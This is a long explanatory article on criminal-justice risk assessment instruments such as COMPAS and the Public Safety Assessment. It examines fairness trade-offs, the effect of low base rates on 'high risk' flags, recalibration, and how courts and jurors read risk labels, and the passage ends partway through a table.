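Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend a different rule, under which a court detains people above a certain risk and releases people below it, whatever their race. In their account, detaining someone prevents a violent crime with probability r, the person's risk. The court treats the drawbacks of detaining someone as equal to c violent crimes, so if c is 0.2, it considers five detentions as bad as one violent crime. Detention is worthwhile whenever r is greater than c, so if c is the same for everyone, the cut-off is too.

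A court that uses separate cut-offs for different groups can always lower expected crime without detaining more people. Suppose it detains white defendants at a risk of 10% or more and black defendants at 20% or more. It would then jail a white man with a 12% risk and release a black man with an 18% risk. If the court swapped them, it would detain the same number of people and could expect less crime.

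To estimate how much this matters, the researchers built their own risk score from the records of 3,377 Broward County defendants. It predicted arrests for violent crime within two years. They compared several rules that each detained 30% of defendants. With a single cut-off, the court would have detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones, and the false positive rates would have been 32% and 14%. Each of the alternatives narrowed some gap at a price:

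| What the rule equalizes | Detainees below the single cut-off | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each racial group detained | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Share detained among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative, so 7% means 107 violent crimes by released defendants where there would have been 100. They also depend on keeping the number of detainees fixed, so for every higher-risk black defendant a rule releases, it has to detain someone with a lower risk. A county could instead release some black defendants without detaining anyone new. It would then have fewer people in jail, but probably more crime.

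Separate cut-offs also face a legal obstacle in the United States. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that courts are suspicious of government decisions based explicitly on race, although they sometimes allow them for a compelling reason.

### The presumption of innocence

The value of c is a moral choice, and defence lawyers argue that the law already partly settles it. The Champion notes that the US Supreme Court calls liberty before trial the norm and detention a "carefully limited exception". A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means accepting that some guilty people will go free. The magazine argues that the state should accept a comparable risk before it jails someone for a crime that has not happened, and so should treat false positives as worse than false negatives.

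Judges have an incentive to detain people rather than release them. A judge may face public anger if someone they release commits a serious crime, but nobody can prove that a person kept in jail would have behaved well outside.

The weight given to each error determines the cut-off. If a false positive has weight F and a false negative has weight N, detention is worthwhile when the risk is above F/(F + N). Chouldechova cites estimates that false negatives are between 2.6 and 15 times as serious as false positives, which would put the cut-off between 28% and 6%. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted gives false positives ten times the weight of false negatives. Applied to detention, it would put the cut-off at 91%, far above the 63% rate of new arrests among black defendants in Broward County who were labelled "medium" or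 "high".

Few people would apply the maxim so literally, and the Supreme Court has described the presumption of innocence as only a rule about who must prove what at trial. Still, the calculation shows that the lawyers' argument is mainly about how many people a court should detain. A higher cut-off means fewer false positives in every group, but it need not make the groups' false positive rates equal. In ProPublica's data, moving the cut-off from "medium" to "high" raised the ratio of black to white defendants' false positive rates. The presumption of innocence does affect which kind of equality to choose, because if needless detention is the graver error, a court that can equalize only one of the two error rates should choose the false positive rate.

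### Does reducing the gap make predictions worse?

A decade after ProPublica's article, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argued that making an instrument fairer doesn't necessarily make its predictions less accurate. They accept that making its results more equal can make it worse at predicting rearrest. But they argue that if arrest records overstate black people's offending, the same adjustment could make the instrument better at predicting reoffending, which is what a court cares about.

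Their main data set has 60,789 COMPAS scores from Broward County, about three for each assessment. They first estimate that black people received scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They present this as the causal effect of race after controlling for criminal history and other factors. However, the variables listed in their appendix include age, sex, marital status and custody status but no count of past arrests or convictions, so the estimate may partly reflect differences in criminal records, which COMPAS uses openly.

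They then trained a standard statistical model on these data and found that it widened the racial gap. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a higher-risk label in the original data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. This part of the data does not record who reoffended, so they trained the model to predict COMPAS's labels. A model that outputs only yes or no tends to exaggerate patterns. If COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to six out of ten people with the same characteristics, the model would give it to all ten. The result is a reason for caution about training new models on old labels, but it does not show that COMPAS itself widens the gaps in arrest records.

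Finally, they adjusted such models to satisfy two kinds of fairness and compared the results with actual rearrests. One adjustment aimed to label equal shares of each group "high risk", and the other aimed for equal error rates. The article treats "low risk" as the positive result, so its false positives are people labelled "low risk" who had a new arrest. The table converts the article's counts, which cover 1,244 people, to the usual convention, in which "high risk" is the positive result. Each cell gives the figure for black people, then the figure for everyone else.

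| Model | Labelled "high risk" | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before aiming for equal shares | 35% / 13% | 18% / 6% | 41% / 69% |
| After | 2% / 1% | 0.6% / 0.2% | 95% / 96% |
| Before aiming for equal error rates | 48% / 22% | 27% / 10% | 24% / 50% |
| After | 25% / 10% | 8% / 3% | 51% / 72% |

The first adjustment achieved near-equality by labelling almost everyone "low risk", including 171 of the 179 people outside the black group who were arrested again. Overpolicing of black people is no reason to discount those arrests, so the adjustment seems closer to giving up on prediction than to correcting for biased records.

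The second adjustment spared 102 people a mistaken "high risk" label, but 110 more people who had a new arrest were labelled "low risk". Someone who considers needless detention the worse error would prefer that result. But much of the improvement came from labelling fewer people "high risk" in both groups, which an agency could also do by raising the cut-off. The false positive rate for black people was still more than twice the rate for others.

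Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that fairness does not bring the usual loss of safety if the adjustment corrects for no more than the actual bias in arrest records. Arrest records cannot show whether this condition holds. It is more plausible for drug offences, where police seem to catch black offenders more often, than for violence, where the 16-state data described earlier suggest the opposite. The estimates by Corbett-Davies and colleagues concern arrests for violence, so this argument does little to overturn them.

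Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite research by Emily Black and others showing that developers can almost always find several models that predict about equally well, some with smaller racial gaps than others. This is compatible with a single cut-off and with the impossibility result, since neither implies that an agency's current instrument is the best available. Black and colleagues want developers to have a duty to look for models with smaller gaps. An agency that has not looked cannot know how much of its instrument's racial gap it could remove with little or no loss of accuracy.

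## How often is a "high risk" label wrong?

Even if an agency uses the model with the smallest racial gap, most people it describes to judges as "high risk" may never have the predicted outcome. The share who don't depends partly on how well the instrument ranks people, but for violence before trial it depends much more on how rare that violence is.

### The effect of a low base rate

Suppose courts release 10,000 people before trial and police later arrest 200 of them for violence, a base rate of 2%. An instrument flags 80 of these 200 people (40%) and 784 of the other 9,800 (8%). Of the 864 people it flags, 80 (9%) are later arrested for violence and 784 (91%) are not.

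This invented flag is fairly good by the standards of the field, with an AUC of 0.66. It is mostly wrong because people without a violent arrest outnumber people with one by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the correct ones. If the same flag predicted something commoner, such as any missed hearing or new arrest, the result would be very different:

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 30% |
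|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 | 3,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 1,200 |
| Flagged without the outcome | 784 | 560 |
| Share of flagged people with the outcome | 9% | 68% |
| Share of unflagged people with the outcome | 1.3% | 22% |

The odds of the outcome connect the two columns. The instrument flags 40% of people with the outcome and 8% of people without it, so a flag multiplies those odds by 40/8, or 5. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, which become 5 to 49, or 9%. A base rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, which become 15 to 7, or 68%. A flag is right more often than wrong only if the base rate is above about 17%. At a base rate of 2%, the instrument would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100 of the people without a violent arrest, instead of 8 in 100, for its flags to be right more often than wrong.

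The instrument would still be perfectly calibrated if it estimated a 9% chance of a violent arrest for flagged people and 1.3% for everyone else. Because violence is rare, the label "high risk" is a poor substitute for the probability. The Champion lists this rarity among the reasons why instruments over-predict risk, but rarity alone does not make a stated probability too high.

### "Low risk" and most of the violence

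In the same example, 120 of the 9,136 people without a flag are arrested for a violent crime. Calling this group "low risk" is right 98.7% of the time, but calling all 10,000 people "low risk" without assessing anyone would be right 98% of the time.

Those 120 people also account for 60% of the violent arrests. Any one person without a flag is unlikely to be violent, but there are more than ten times as many people without a flag as with one. If a court detained everyone with a flag and released everyone else, more than half of the violent arrests would still happen.

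The imbalance was greater in Kentucky. In *The Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues tested the PSA on 164,597 cases in which the state had released the defendant. Unflagged defendants accounted for 1,501 of the 1,826 violent arrests, or 82%, yet 97 out of 100 flags were not followed by a violent arrest. Using accurate figures, a reporter who looked into the arrests might decide that the instrument was too lenient, while a defence lawyer who looked into the flags might decide that it was too harsh.

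A "low risk" label doesn't always mean that the outcome is rare. About three in ten people labeled "low risk" by COMPAS in Broward County were arrested again within two years, a higher rate than many other instruments have for their "high risk" groups.

### What followed the PSA's violence flag

Courts and researchers have counted how often a violent arrest or charge followed the PSA's flag in several places, with very different results.

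| People released | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to develop the PSA | 4% to 11% | 1% to 3% |
| Kentucky, first six months | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Kentucky, first 18 months | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Cook County, October 2017 to December 2018 | 1% | 0.5% |
| New Jersey, 2017 defendants | 14.4% | 4.8% |
| New Jersey, 2018 defendants | 11.3% | 4.8% |

In every row, at least 85% of flagged people had no new arrest or charge for violence. The rows are otherwise hard to compare.

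The development figures come from *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the instrument. The 8% figure that critics gave the Illinois commission falls within the range it reports.

The two Kentucky rows contradict each other. *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), published by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), gives the higher figure for flagged people. It reported that flagged defendants were 17 times as likely as others to be arrested for a violent crime. DeMichele's team studied an 18-month period that included those six months and found that flagged defendants were three times as likely.

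More time and more cases cannot easily explain the gap. The foundation counted 56,866 released people and said that 6% of them, or about 3,400, had a flag. If 8.6% of those had a violent arrest, that is about 290 people. But DeMichele and colleagues found only 325 violent arrests of flagged people in 18 months, which would leave about 35 for the last 12 months. The overall rate of violent arrests was about 1% in both reports, so the reports differ mainly in which defendants had the flag.

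One possible reason is that DeMichele's team recalculated every score from the PSA's published rules, while Kentucky had changed the instrument in mid-2014. Their lower figure deserves more trust because they give the counts behind it and used many more cases. The International Association of Chiefs of Police repeated the larger claim in *Reducing Crime and Unnecessary Detention*, and Kentucky's courts were still teaching it years later. When a journalist asked about it for The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, a spokesperson for the courts called it a mistake.

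Kentucky's figures also show that a yes-or-no flag can separate groups whose rates of violent arrest differ by well under one percentage point. The PSA scores people from 1 to 6 for violence and flags those with a 5 or 6. Among white defendants, 2.0% of those with a 4 had a violent arrest, compared with 2.6% of those with a 5. Among black defendants, the rates were 2.9% and 3.1%. Black defendants just below the cut-off therefore had a slightly higher rate than white defendants just above it, though that difference is small enough to be chance. In New Mexico, Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* found that the flag performed poorly for black defendants.

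The 3% rate of violent arrest covers only flagged people who were released. Courts in Kentucky kept about 31% of defendants in jail, and the most dangerous flagged people may have been among them. If courts had detained half of the flagged people, and those detained would have had violent arrests at three times the rate of the rest, the rate for all flagged people would be 6%, and 94% would still have had no violent arrest. Judges also had little chance to use the flag itself in deciding whom to detain, because only a pilot group saw it before July 2014.

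Cook County, which includes Chicago, still uses the PSA, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond (2026), a campaign group. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Chief Judge Evans releases bail reform report* gives only an overall rate. Of 24,504 felony defendants released over 15 months, 147 (0.6%) had a new violent charge. The Appeal calculated separate rates for flagged and unflagged people from the court's data.

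The Coalition to End Money Bond's *Protecting Pretrial Freedom* (2019) reports another pair of rates that are easy to confuse with these. Of the 2,874 people with the highest risk score, 20 (0.7%) had a violent arrest, compared with 0.5% of people with lower scores. That score is a 6 on the PSA's scale for any new arrest, which is separate from the violence flag.

The court's 0.6% is low partly because it counted fewer kinds of offence and followed people for a short time. Austin and Naro-Ware (2020) report in *Why Bail Reform is Safe and Effective* that the *Chicago Tribune* got 2.4% by including domestic violence, battery and simple assault, and that the court had followed people for an average of only 154 days. In *Dollars and Sense in Cook County*, Stemen and Olson followed defendants until their cases ended or for 12 months, whichever came first. They counted any new case, including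 a misdemeanour, in which the main charge was an offence against a person, and found a rate of 3%, five times the court's figure.

These broader counts do not separate flagged people from the rest, but if the rate for flagged people rose in the same proportion, it would be about 5%. The claim that the flag is wrong 99% of the time in Cook County therefore holds for a narrow definition of violence and a fairly short follow-up period.

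The New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature* gives the 14.4% rate for people with the flag. The Appeal describes it as the rate for the "highest risk category", which could suggest a smaller and more extreme group. A year later the rate was 11.3%, according to the Judiciary's report for 2019.

New Jersey counts simple assault with an injury as violence. Its researchers followed people for up to 22 months, until their cases ended or until 31 October of the next year. Most of the violent charges were for less serious crimes, and only 0.4% of defendants released in 2018 were charged with a new offence so serious that the law bars early release from prison.

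A spokesman for New Jersey's courts suggested to The Appeal that release rates might explain part of the difference between places. New Jersey released 96% of defendants, Cook County 84% and Kentucky 69%. The suggestion is reasonable, since a court that releases more people will usually have to release riskier ones. But Cook County released more people than Kentucky and had a lower rate of violence among flagged defendants.

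New Jersey's 96% also includes people who received a summons and never went to jail, who made up about 71% of defendants in 2017. Courts released 80% of the people whom police took to jail on a warrant in 2018. The broad definition and the long follow-up probably explain more of New Jersey's high rate than the courts' willingness to release people does.

### Labels for commoner outcomes

A "high risk" label is wrong less often when the instrument predicts a more common event, as expected. Ohio's pretrial instrument estimates the chance that someone will miss court or have a new arrest. *Starke County* (Lowder, Foudray and colleagues, 2022) summarises the instrument's original test, in which researchers followed 452 defendants for an average of 12 months. Overall, 16% missed court or had a new arrest. The rates were 5% for people labelled "low", 18% for "moderate" and 30% for "high".

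So the "high risk" label was still wrong about seven times in ten, though much less often than the PSA's flag in Kentucky, which was wrong 97 times in 100. In Broward County, where new arrests within two years were even more common, COMPAS's "medium" and "high" labels were wrong about four times in ten.

Indiana adopted the Ohio instrument with the same seven questions and the same cut-offs. Lowder's team tested it on 303 people released before trial in rural Starke County, in northern Indiana. The outcome in this table is a missed hearing or an arrest for a new offence.

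| Risk label | Ohio | Starke County |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 15% |
| Moderate | 18% | 32% |
| High | 30% | 41% |

People labelled "low" in Starke County had the outcome at almost the same rate as people labelled "moderate" in Ohio. The Starke figures are rough, since only 74 people were labelled "low" and 11 of them had the outcome. People in Starke County spent an average of about nine months at liberty, less than the follow-up in Ohio, so longer observation cannot explain the higher rates. When the researchers also counted returns to jail without a new offence, the rates rose to 27% for "low" and 50% for "high".

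Arrest rates among people with the same PSA score for new arrests vary even more. The Appeal reports that 55% of people with a 6 in the development data had a new arrest. The rate was 26% in Kentucky, 24% in Cook County and 62% in New Jersey in 2017. A person with the lowest possible score in New Jersey had a 10% chance of a new charge, almost the same chance as a person with a 3 in Kentucky.

### New places and old data

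A change in the base rate alone changes what a flag means. If a county's base rate were 1% instead of 2%, the invented flag would mean a chance of just under 5% instead of 9%, even with the same questions, weights and cut-off.

Base rates differ between places for many reasons besides how people behave, including uneven policing. Courts in one state may take twice as long to finish a case, which gives defendants twice as much time in which they could be arrested again. The definition of violence can also differ, as in Cook County and New Jersey. Ray Dalton's record would get him flagged in all of these places, but the flag might mean a chance of 1%, 3% or 14%.

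The PSA's developers tried to avoid the problem by using data from many places. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* lists seven states, the District of Columbia and the federal courts as sources. Researchers selected the 746,525 cases in which courts had released the defendant and looked for facts that predicted the outcomes across jurisdictions. This is a good way to find predictors that work widely, but it doesn't produce a percentage that is right everywhere, because an average across many places may not match any one of them.

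The mix of cases also differed from that of the PSA's main users, which are counties and states. DeMichele's team notes that about 900,000 of the 1.5 million cases in the full collection came from federal courts. The researchers who built the federal courts' own instrument had decided against relying on an existing one because they thought federal defendants differed too much from others.

An instrument can also become outdated while it stays in the same jurisdiction. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, use the term "zombie predictions" for estimates that rest on data from before a reform and are still used after conditions have changed. For example, text message reminders of court dates cut missed hearings by as much as a quarter in studies cited by The Appeal. In Kentucky, 32% of people who scored 6 for risk of missing court did miss a hearing. If reminders cut that rate by a quarter,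 to 24%, a judge who relied on the old figure would overstate the risk by a third.

Reforms can also push the number up. Stemen and Olson found that after Cook County's chief judge told judges in 2017 to avoid money bail where they could, the share of released defendants who missed a hearing rose from 17% to 20%. The shares with a new case of any kind and with a new violent case stayed the same. Old data would have slightly understated the risk of missed hearings there but been about right for new crime. An agency cannot assume that its old figures err in a particular direction.

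### Local recalibration

An agency can correct a wrong percentage fairly simply. It groups people whom courts have recently released by score, calculates the percentage of each group that had the outcome, and reports those percentages instead of the old ones. If Cook County had been quoting the development data, it would replace 55% with 24% for people who score 6 for a new arrest. DeMichele told The Appeal that regular recalibration could make instruments more accurate. He also doubted that many places were ready for it, and asked how many judges or prosecutors even knew how often people in their courts missed hearings.

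Arnold Ventures replied to The Appeal that the PSA works the same way everywhere, and that courts can take local conditions into account when they decide what to do at each risk level. To do that sensibly, courts need to know their local rearrest rates. A county can't sensibly decide whether a score of 6 warrants weekly meetings until it knows whether that score means a 24% or a 62% chance of a new arrest.

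Under the rules for using the PSA, local courts control only part of this. APPR forbids them to change the nine facts, the points or the conversion to a six-point score, and requires them to report the risk of violence as a flag. It advises them to test the instrument locally every few years and to present the scores as chances of success. A county can therefore report its own percentages but cannot move the cut-off for the flag, even if it finds that the flag means a 1% chance of violence.

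A successful local test also doesn't necessarily mean that the percentages are right. APPR counts the PSA as valid where people with higher scores have worse outcomes, and reports that it passed in New Jersey, among other places. An instrument can meet that standard in two states even if the same score corresponds to a rate of 26% in one and 62% in the other. A judge who hears that an instrument has been "validated" should still ask for the local rates.

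Recalibration corrects the percentages but doesn't change how people are ranked. If reminders mostly help forgetful people with several missed hearings on their records, those people may no longer be the most likely to miss court, and the agency would need new weights. Recalibration also requires more cases than a small county may have. Starke County had 303 usable cases from five years, so a flag that marked 6% of them would give it 18 flagged people to study. If their true risk of a violent arrest were 3%, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no such arrests, and even if it were 9%, the chance would still be 18%. The county could not tell the two risks apart, so it would have to pool its data with similar counties and accept an estimate less specific to its own residents.

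### Is "high risk" a forecast?

One reply to all these percentages is that risk labels are only relative. If "high risk" means no more than "riskier than other people", an uneventful release does not prove the label wrong. In the invented example, a flagged person is about seven times as likely to be arrested for a violent offense as an unflagged one. Desmarais and colleagues likewise reject the claim that violence is too rare to predict, because instruments do much better than chance.

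They are right that an instrument can rank people usefully even when the outcome is rare. Suppose a pretrial office can offer extra help to only 864 of the 10,000 people in the example. If it picks them at random, it will reach about 17 of the 200 who would go on to have a violent arrest. If it picks the flagged people, it will reach 80. The flag is useful for this purpose even though it is "wrong" 91% of the time, because the office doesn't have to believe that any one of them will probably hurt someone, and a person who didn't need help loses little by getting it.

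But a ratio is a poor guide to how much danger there is. In both Kentucky and New Jersey, flagged people were about three times as likely as others to have a violent arrest or charge. The difference was two people in every 100 in Kentucky and almost ten in New Jersey. The ratio can even fall as the danger grows. When the base rate in the invented example rises from 2% to 30%, the chance that a flagged person has the outcome rises from 9% to 68%, but the ratio drops from seven to three.

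Relative figures can also make a weak warning sound strong. The Arnold Foundation's "17 times" and its 8.6% describe the same people in Kentucky. New Jersey's courts called the flag an "accurate predictor" because the rate of new violent charges was three times as high among flagged people, although about 86% of them had no such charge. Both statements are defensible, but a judge who hears only the relative figure will probably picture a much more dangerous defendant.

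The reply fails once a court uses the label to decide whether someone is dangerous enough to jail, because a ranking doesn't show how much risk a person poses. Cook County's 2017 order allowed a judge to refuse bail if the defendant posed a "real and present threat" to someone. A person whose risk is 1% may be twice as risky as most defendants and still be far from posing such a threat. In New Orleans, the flag leads to a recommendation that Dalton have a detention hearing. A rule like that treats the flag as a sign that his risk has passed some level that matters, whatever its developers meant by it.

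Developers could fairly put part of the blame on the local officials who wrote the rule, but the PSA's own rules require a yes-or-no flag, and a judge who sees only a "yes" doesn't learn how large the risk is or which group to compare it with. Experiments can test what judges and others assume when this information is missing. A court could also provide some of it. Cook County, using its own definition of violence, could tell judges that 99% of flagged people have no new violent charge while awaiting trial, compared with 99.5% of everyone else.

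## What do readers take "high risk" and "low risk" to mean?

A judge who sees only a risk label has to guess the percentage behind it. This is hard because developers and agencies use very different cut-offs for "high".

### One word, several cut-offs

Dutch probation officers can choose from several instruments, which set different thresholds for "high" risk. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the OxRec threshold is a 50% chance of any reoffending and a 30% chance of violent reoffending. On the Static-99R, which covers sexual offences, it is 19.6%. A 20% chance is therefore "low" for any reoffending, "medium" for violent reoffending and "high" for sexual reoffending.

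Cut-offs can differ for good reasons. For example, a court may want to act on a smaller chance of rape than of shoplifting. But the label alone doesn't show which cut-off applies. OxRec's software gives officers a percentage as well as a label, while the software for the Static-99R gives only points and a label, and the Inspectorate saw a risk that staff would misread the result. Only a few of the 97 published rulings that mention OxRec's estimates include the percentage, although the probation service's reports to the court state it.

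Officers can also complete a second questionnaire, the STABLE-2007, about the same man. If the result is "high", they should raise his Static-99R label by one level, under the service's handbook. A man whose Static-99R score implies about a 10% chance of reoffending can therefore also be labelled "high". The extra answers may well justify the change, but nobody has tested the combined label on Dutch offenders.

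The Static-99R's percentages depend on the comparison group. For men who score 6, the lowest score that counts as "high", Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* gives two rates of sexual reoffending within five years: 31.2% in a high-risk, high-needs group and 14.7% in routine samples. An expert could truthfully quote either rate for the same man, and the label would be "high" in both cases.

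### Choosing a cut-off

*Washington's Offender Accountability Act*, a Washington State Institute for Public Policy study of 22,533 offenders, found no score on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a widely used instrument, at which recidivism rates changed distinctly. Without a sharp jump in reoffending to provide an obvious cut-off, someone has to choose the score at which "high risk" begins.

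One method is to rank people and give the top label to a fixed share of them, as COMPAS does with its deciles. The developers of the Violence Risk Scale–Sexual Offense Version (VRS-SO), which covers treatment needs as well as criminal record, set its levels in a similar way. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) explains that the highest level contains the top 5% of scores and the middle level about half.

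Other developers start from the rate of reoffending. The *IPPI-RAT Recidivism Risk Categories*, from a US military instrument for violence between partners, use "high" for groups in which about one in three people will injure someone again. "High" is the middle of three labels, below "very high", which means about two in three.

Agencies can also publish cut-offs in points. The US federal Bureau of Prisons' *FSA Cut Points* puts a man with 46 points for general reoffending in "high" and a woman with 46 points in "medium". This may be fair, since the same score may not mean the same risk for men and women, but the list gives no reoffending rates that would let a reader check.

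| Instrument | Where "high" begins |
|---|---|
| OxRec, any reoffending | 50% |
| OxRec, violent reoffending | 30% |
| Static-99R, as used in the Netherlands | 19.6% |
| IPPI-RAT | A group rate of about 1 in 3 |
| COMPAS | The top three deciles of the norm group |
| US federal prisons, general reoffending | 44 points for men, 50 for women |

Each method involves a value judgement of the kind Scurich objects to. Someone who uses fixed shares decides how many people to treat as dangerous, and someone who uses rates decides how much danger is too much. The choice can affect many people. Hogan and Olver describe a clinic for sexual offenders that tried out a new set of levels, which moved 45% of its patients from the lowest of five categories to the middle one without any change in their scores. Their probation officers might have read the new category as a reason for closer supervision.

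Any cut-off also discards information. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* notes that risk bands can hide differences in risk and make estimates less precise. OxRec, for example, labels both a 31% and a 49% chance of any reoffending "medium". The State of Oregon avoids this loss by showing both the percentage and the label. In its example, an offender has a 39% chance of a new felony conviction within three years, and separately chosen cut-offs determine whether that is labelled low, medium or high.

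### Readers disagree

Readers of reports often know nothing about these cut-offs, so they rely on their own sense of the words. Training in risk assessment doesn't seem to solve the problem. Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008) surveyed 60 forensic clinicians for *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* and found that they disagreed about what the verbal terms meant. The clinicians also used different terms for the risk of the same group of violent offenders depending on which group they compared it with. If judges do the same, a defendant's risk may look different when his case follows a murder than when it follows several shoplifting cases.

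*What's Risk Got to Do With It* (McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on people who work in courts. The researchers recruited 309 people who handle juvenile cases in the United States, about 79% of them probation officers and 15% judges or magistrates. Each read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers varied only his race and his risk label, and asked how likely he was to commit another crime in the next year. Later they asked about youths in general.

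| Risk label | Michael, any new crime | Youths in general, any new crime | Youths in general, violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 55% | 73% | 57% |

These averages rise in the right order, so the labels conveyed some information. But individual answers for Michael ranged from 0% to 50% when he was labelled "low risk", and from 0% to about 90% when he was labelled "high" or "very high". Some people who read "low" therefore thought him more likely to offend than some who read "high" did. Answers also differed by occupation. For youths in general, probation staff put the chance of a violent crime after a "high" label at 44%, and judges put it at 38%.

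The labels were also easy to miss. The researchers excluded another 221 people for failing questions about the basic facts of the case, and 123 of them had not correctly reported Michael's risk label.

People's estimates averaged 41% when Michael was white and 36% when he was black, the opposite of what one would expect if they were prejudiced against black youths. The comparison is imperfect because more of the people who read about a black Michael answered the question about his race incorrectly and were left out of the results. Participants may also have guessed that the study was about race. His race did not significantly change how the label affected their estimates or their decisions.

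In the next part of the story, Michael tested positive for marijuana while on probation. People's own estimates of his risk affected whether they would send him to a residential facility, but his risk label had no significant direct effect. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher put the chance of sending him there about two points higher. The effect was weak, and most people preferred treatment or a warning. Still, two officers who read the same label could treat him differently because they estimated his risk differently.

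Few participants could have looked up the right percentage. Only 33 said that the reports in their area gave a percentage chance of reoffending, and 18 of those 33 worked in states whose instruments had no such figures.

### Readers overestimate

Readers could disagree and still be right on average. To show that they overestimate risk, researchers need a correct figure to compare with their estimates, and they had none for Michael. McPhee and colleagues cite rearrest rates of 16% to 40% within two to three years for youths with no earlier court record. Their participants' average estimate for Michael, across all the labels, was 38% within one year. That looks too high, but participants were estimating crimes, and not every crime leads to an arrest.

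The estimates for violence are harder to defend. Participants thought that 61% of "high risk" youths would commit another crime and that 43% would commit a violent one, which implies that about seven in ten of those who reoffended would commit a violent crime. Violent crimes account for less than a third of youth arrests. "High risk" youths may be more violent than others, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

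In other experiments, an expert provides the correct figure. In one, 103 people who had served on criminal juries read about a defendant and then received an expert's assessment of his risk of violence. Some were told that his risk of reoffending was 17% within seven years and 31% within ten. Others got a risk label, and others a description of the supervision and treatment he would need. Participants' estimates of his risk ranged from about 40% to 62%. Those given the figures rated his risk lowest, but even they overestimated it.

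This suggests that the label is only part of the problem. Many readers already expect high rates of reoffending, especially for sexual offences. Palo Alto University's summary cites research in which 75% to 80% of laypeople believed that sexual offenders would reoffend, while the recorded reoffending rate was about 11.5%. The true rate must be higher, but these instruments predict recorded offences.

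### Readers discount "low"

If readers merely added 20 points to every estimate, a low score would still help a defendant as much as a high score hurt him. An experiment by Varela and colleagues (2014), which Palo Alto University summarises, suggests that it may not. The participants were 211 people who had reported for jury duty. They read about a Mr. Donaldson, a sexual offender with a Static-99R score of either 1 or 6, and each saw his result in one of three forms:

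| | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk label | Low | High |
| Compared with the typical sexual offender | Three-quarters of the rate | 2.91 times the rate |
| Arrested again for a sexual offence within five years | 9.4% | 31.2% |

Across all versions, 95% of participants thought that Donaldson would commit another sexual offence within five years. Those who saw a low score were more likely than those who saw a high score to say that the result was hard to understand, and they considered it less important. Participants rated the result most important when it was the word "high" and least important when it was "low".

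Almost 80% of the people who read that his rate was about three-quarters of the typical offender's still said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend. This was the clearest sign that people disregarded good news. Some may not have understood the fraction, but three-quarters is a simple one, and it seems more likely that many of them had already made up their minds about sexual offenders.

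People who saw the label "low" gave the lowest ratings of Donaldson's risk of any version, but their ratings were not significantly lower than those from people who saw the same score as a number. With only about 35 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the label. Sexual offenders are also an extreme case, and readers may judge a "low risk" shoplifter more fairly.

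### Do numbers work better?

Varela and colleagues' results give only mixed support for replacing labels with numbers. Numbers removed the exaggeration, since people rated the high-scoring Donaldson as less dangerous when they saw 31.2% than when they saw "high". But numbers also removed most of the difference between the ratings of a low-scoring and a high-scoring man. People who saw 9.4% rated Donaldson almost the same as people who saw 31.2%, although the second recorded risk was more than three times as high.

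Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, found the same pattern in mock jurors' verdicts. The jurors considered whether to commit a sexual offender, which means confining him after his sentence because he is likely to offend again. The study used four risk levels from the Static-99R. Jurors committed more men at higher levels when they saw labels, but not when they saw numbers. They also overestimated the risk, most of all when they saw labels for the higher levels. They made little use of the four levels, apparently treating each man as simply "low" or "high".

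Critics of risk labels tend to overlook that labels help readers interpret a score. Someone who has never seen a table of reoffending rates cannot know whether 31% is unusual. With a label, they can at least see whether the developers consider that rate high, though this is the developers' opinion.

One solution is to give both the label and a percentage. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 155 former jurors, who heard a recording of an expert's testimony about a defendant. People who heard only that he was a "medium" risk, or only what treatment and supervision he needed, severely overestimated the chance that he would be violent. Those who heard a percentage gave estimates closer to the expert's, and adding the label and the treatment plan to the percentage did not make their estimates worse.

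According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, adding a bar chart and an example from medicine made no difference to people who already had the percentage. When the researchers asked about a period that the expert had not mentioned, people overestimated the risk whichever version they had heard. Which version people heard also didn't affect the sentence they chose or whether they would release him. Hilton and colleagues found that adding words to a stated probability did not change clinicians' hypothetical decisions.

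### Practitioners who saw the rates

Jurors rarely see risk scores outside a few kinds of hearing, so the responses of judges, lawyers and probation officers matter more. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, tested those responses before the state's sentencing commission introduced its own instrument. They sent 200 practitioners, including 24 judges, summaries of six real cases and asked how likely each offender was to be arrested within three years. They then showed the practitioners each offender's score and the actual rearrest rate for people with that score, and asked again.

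| Case | Rearrest rate for that score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
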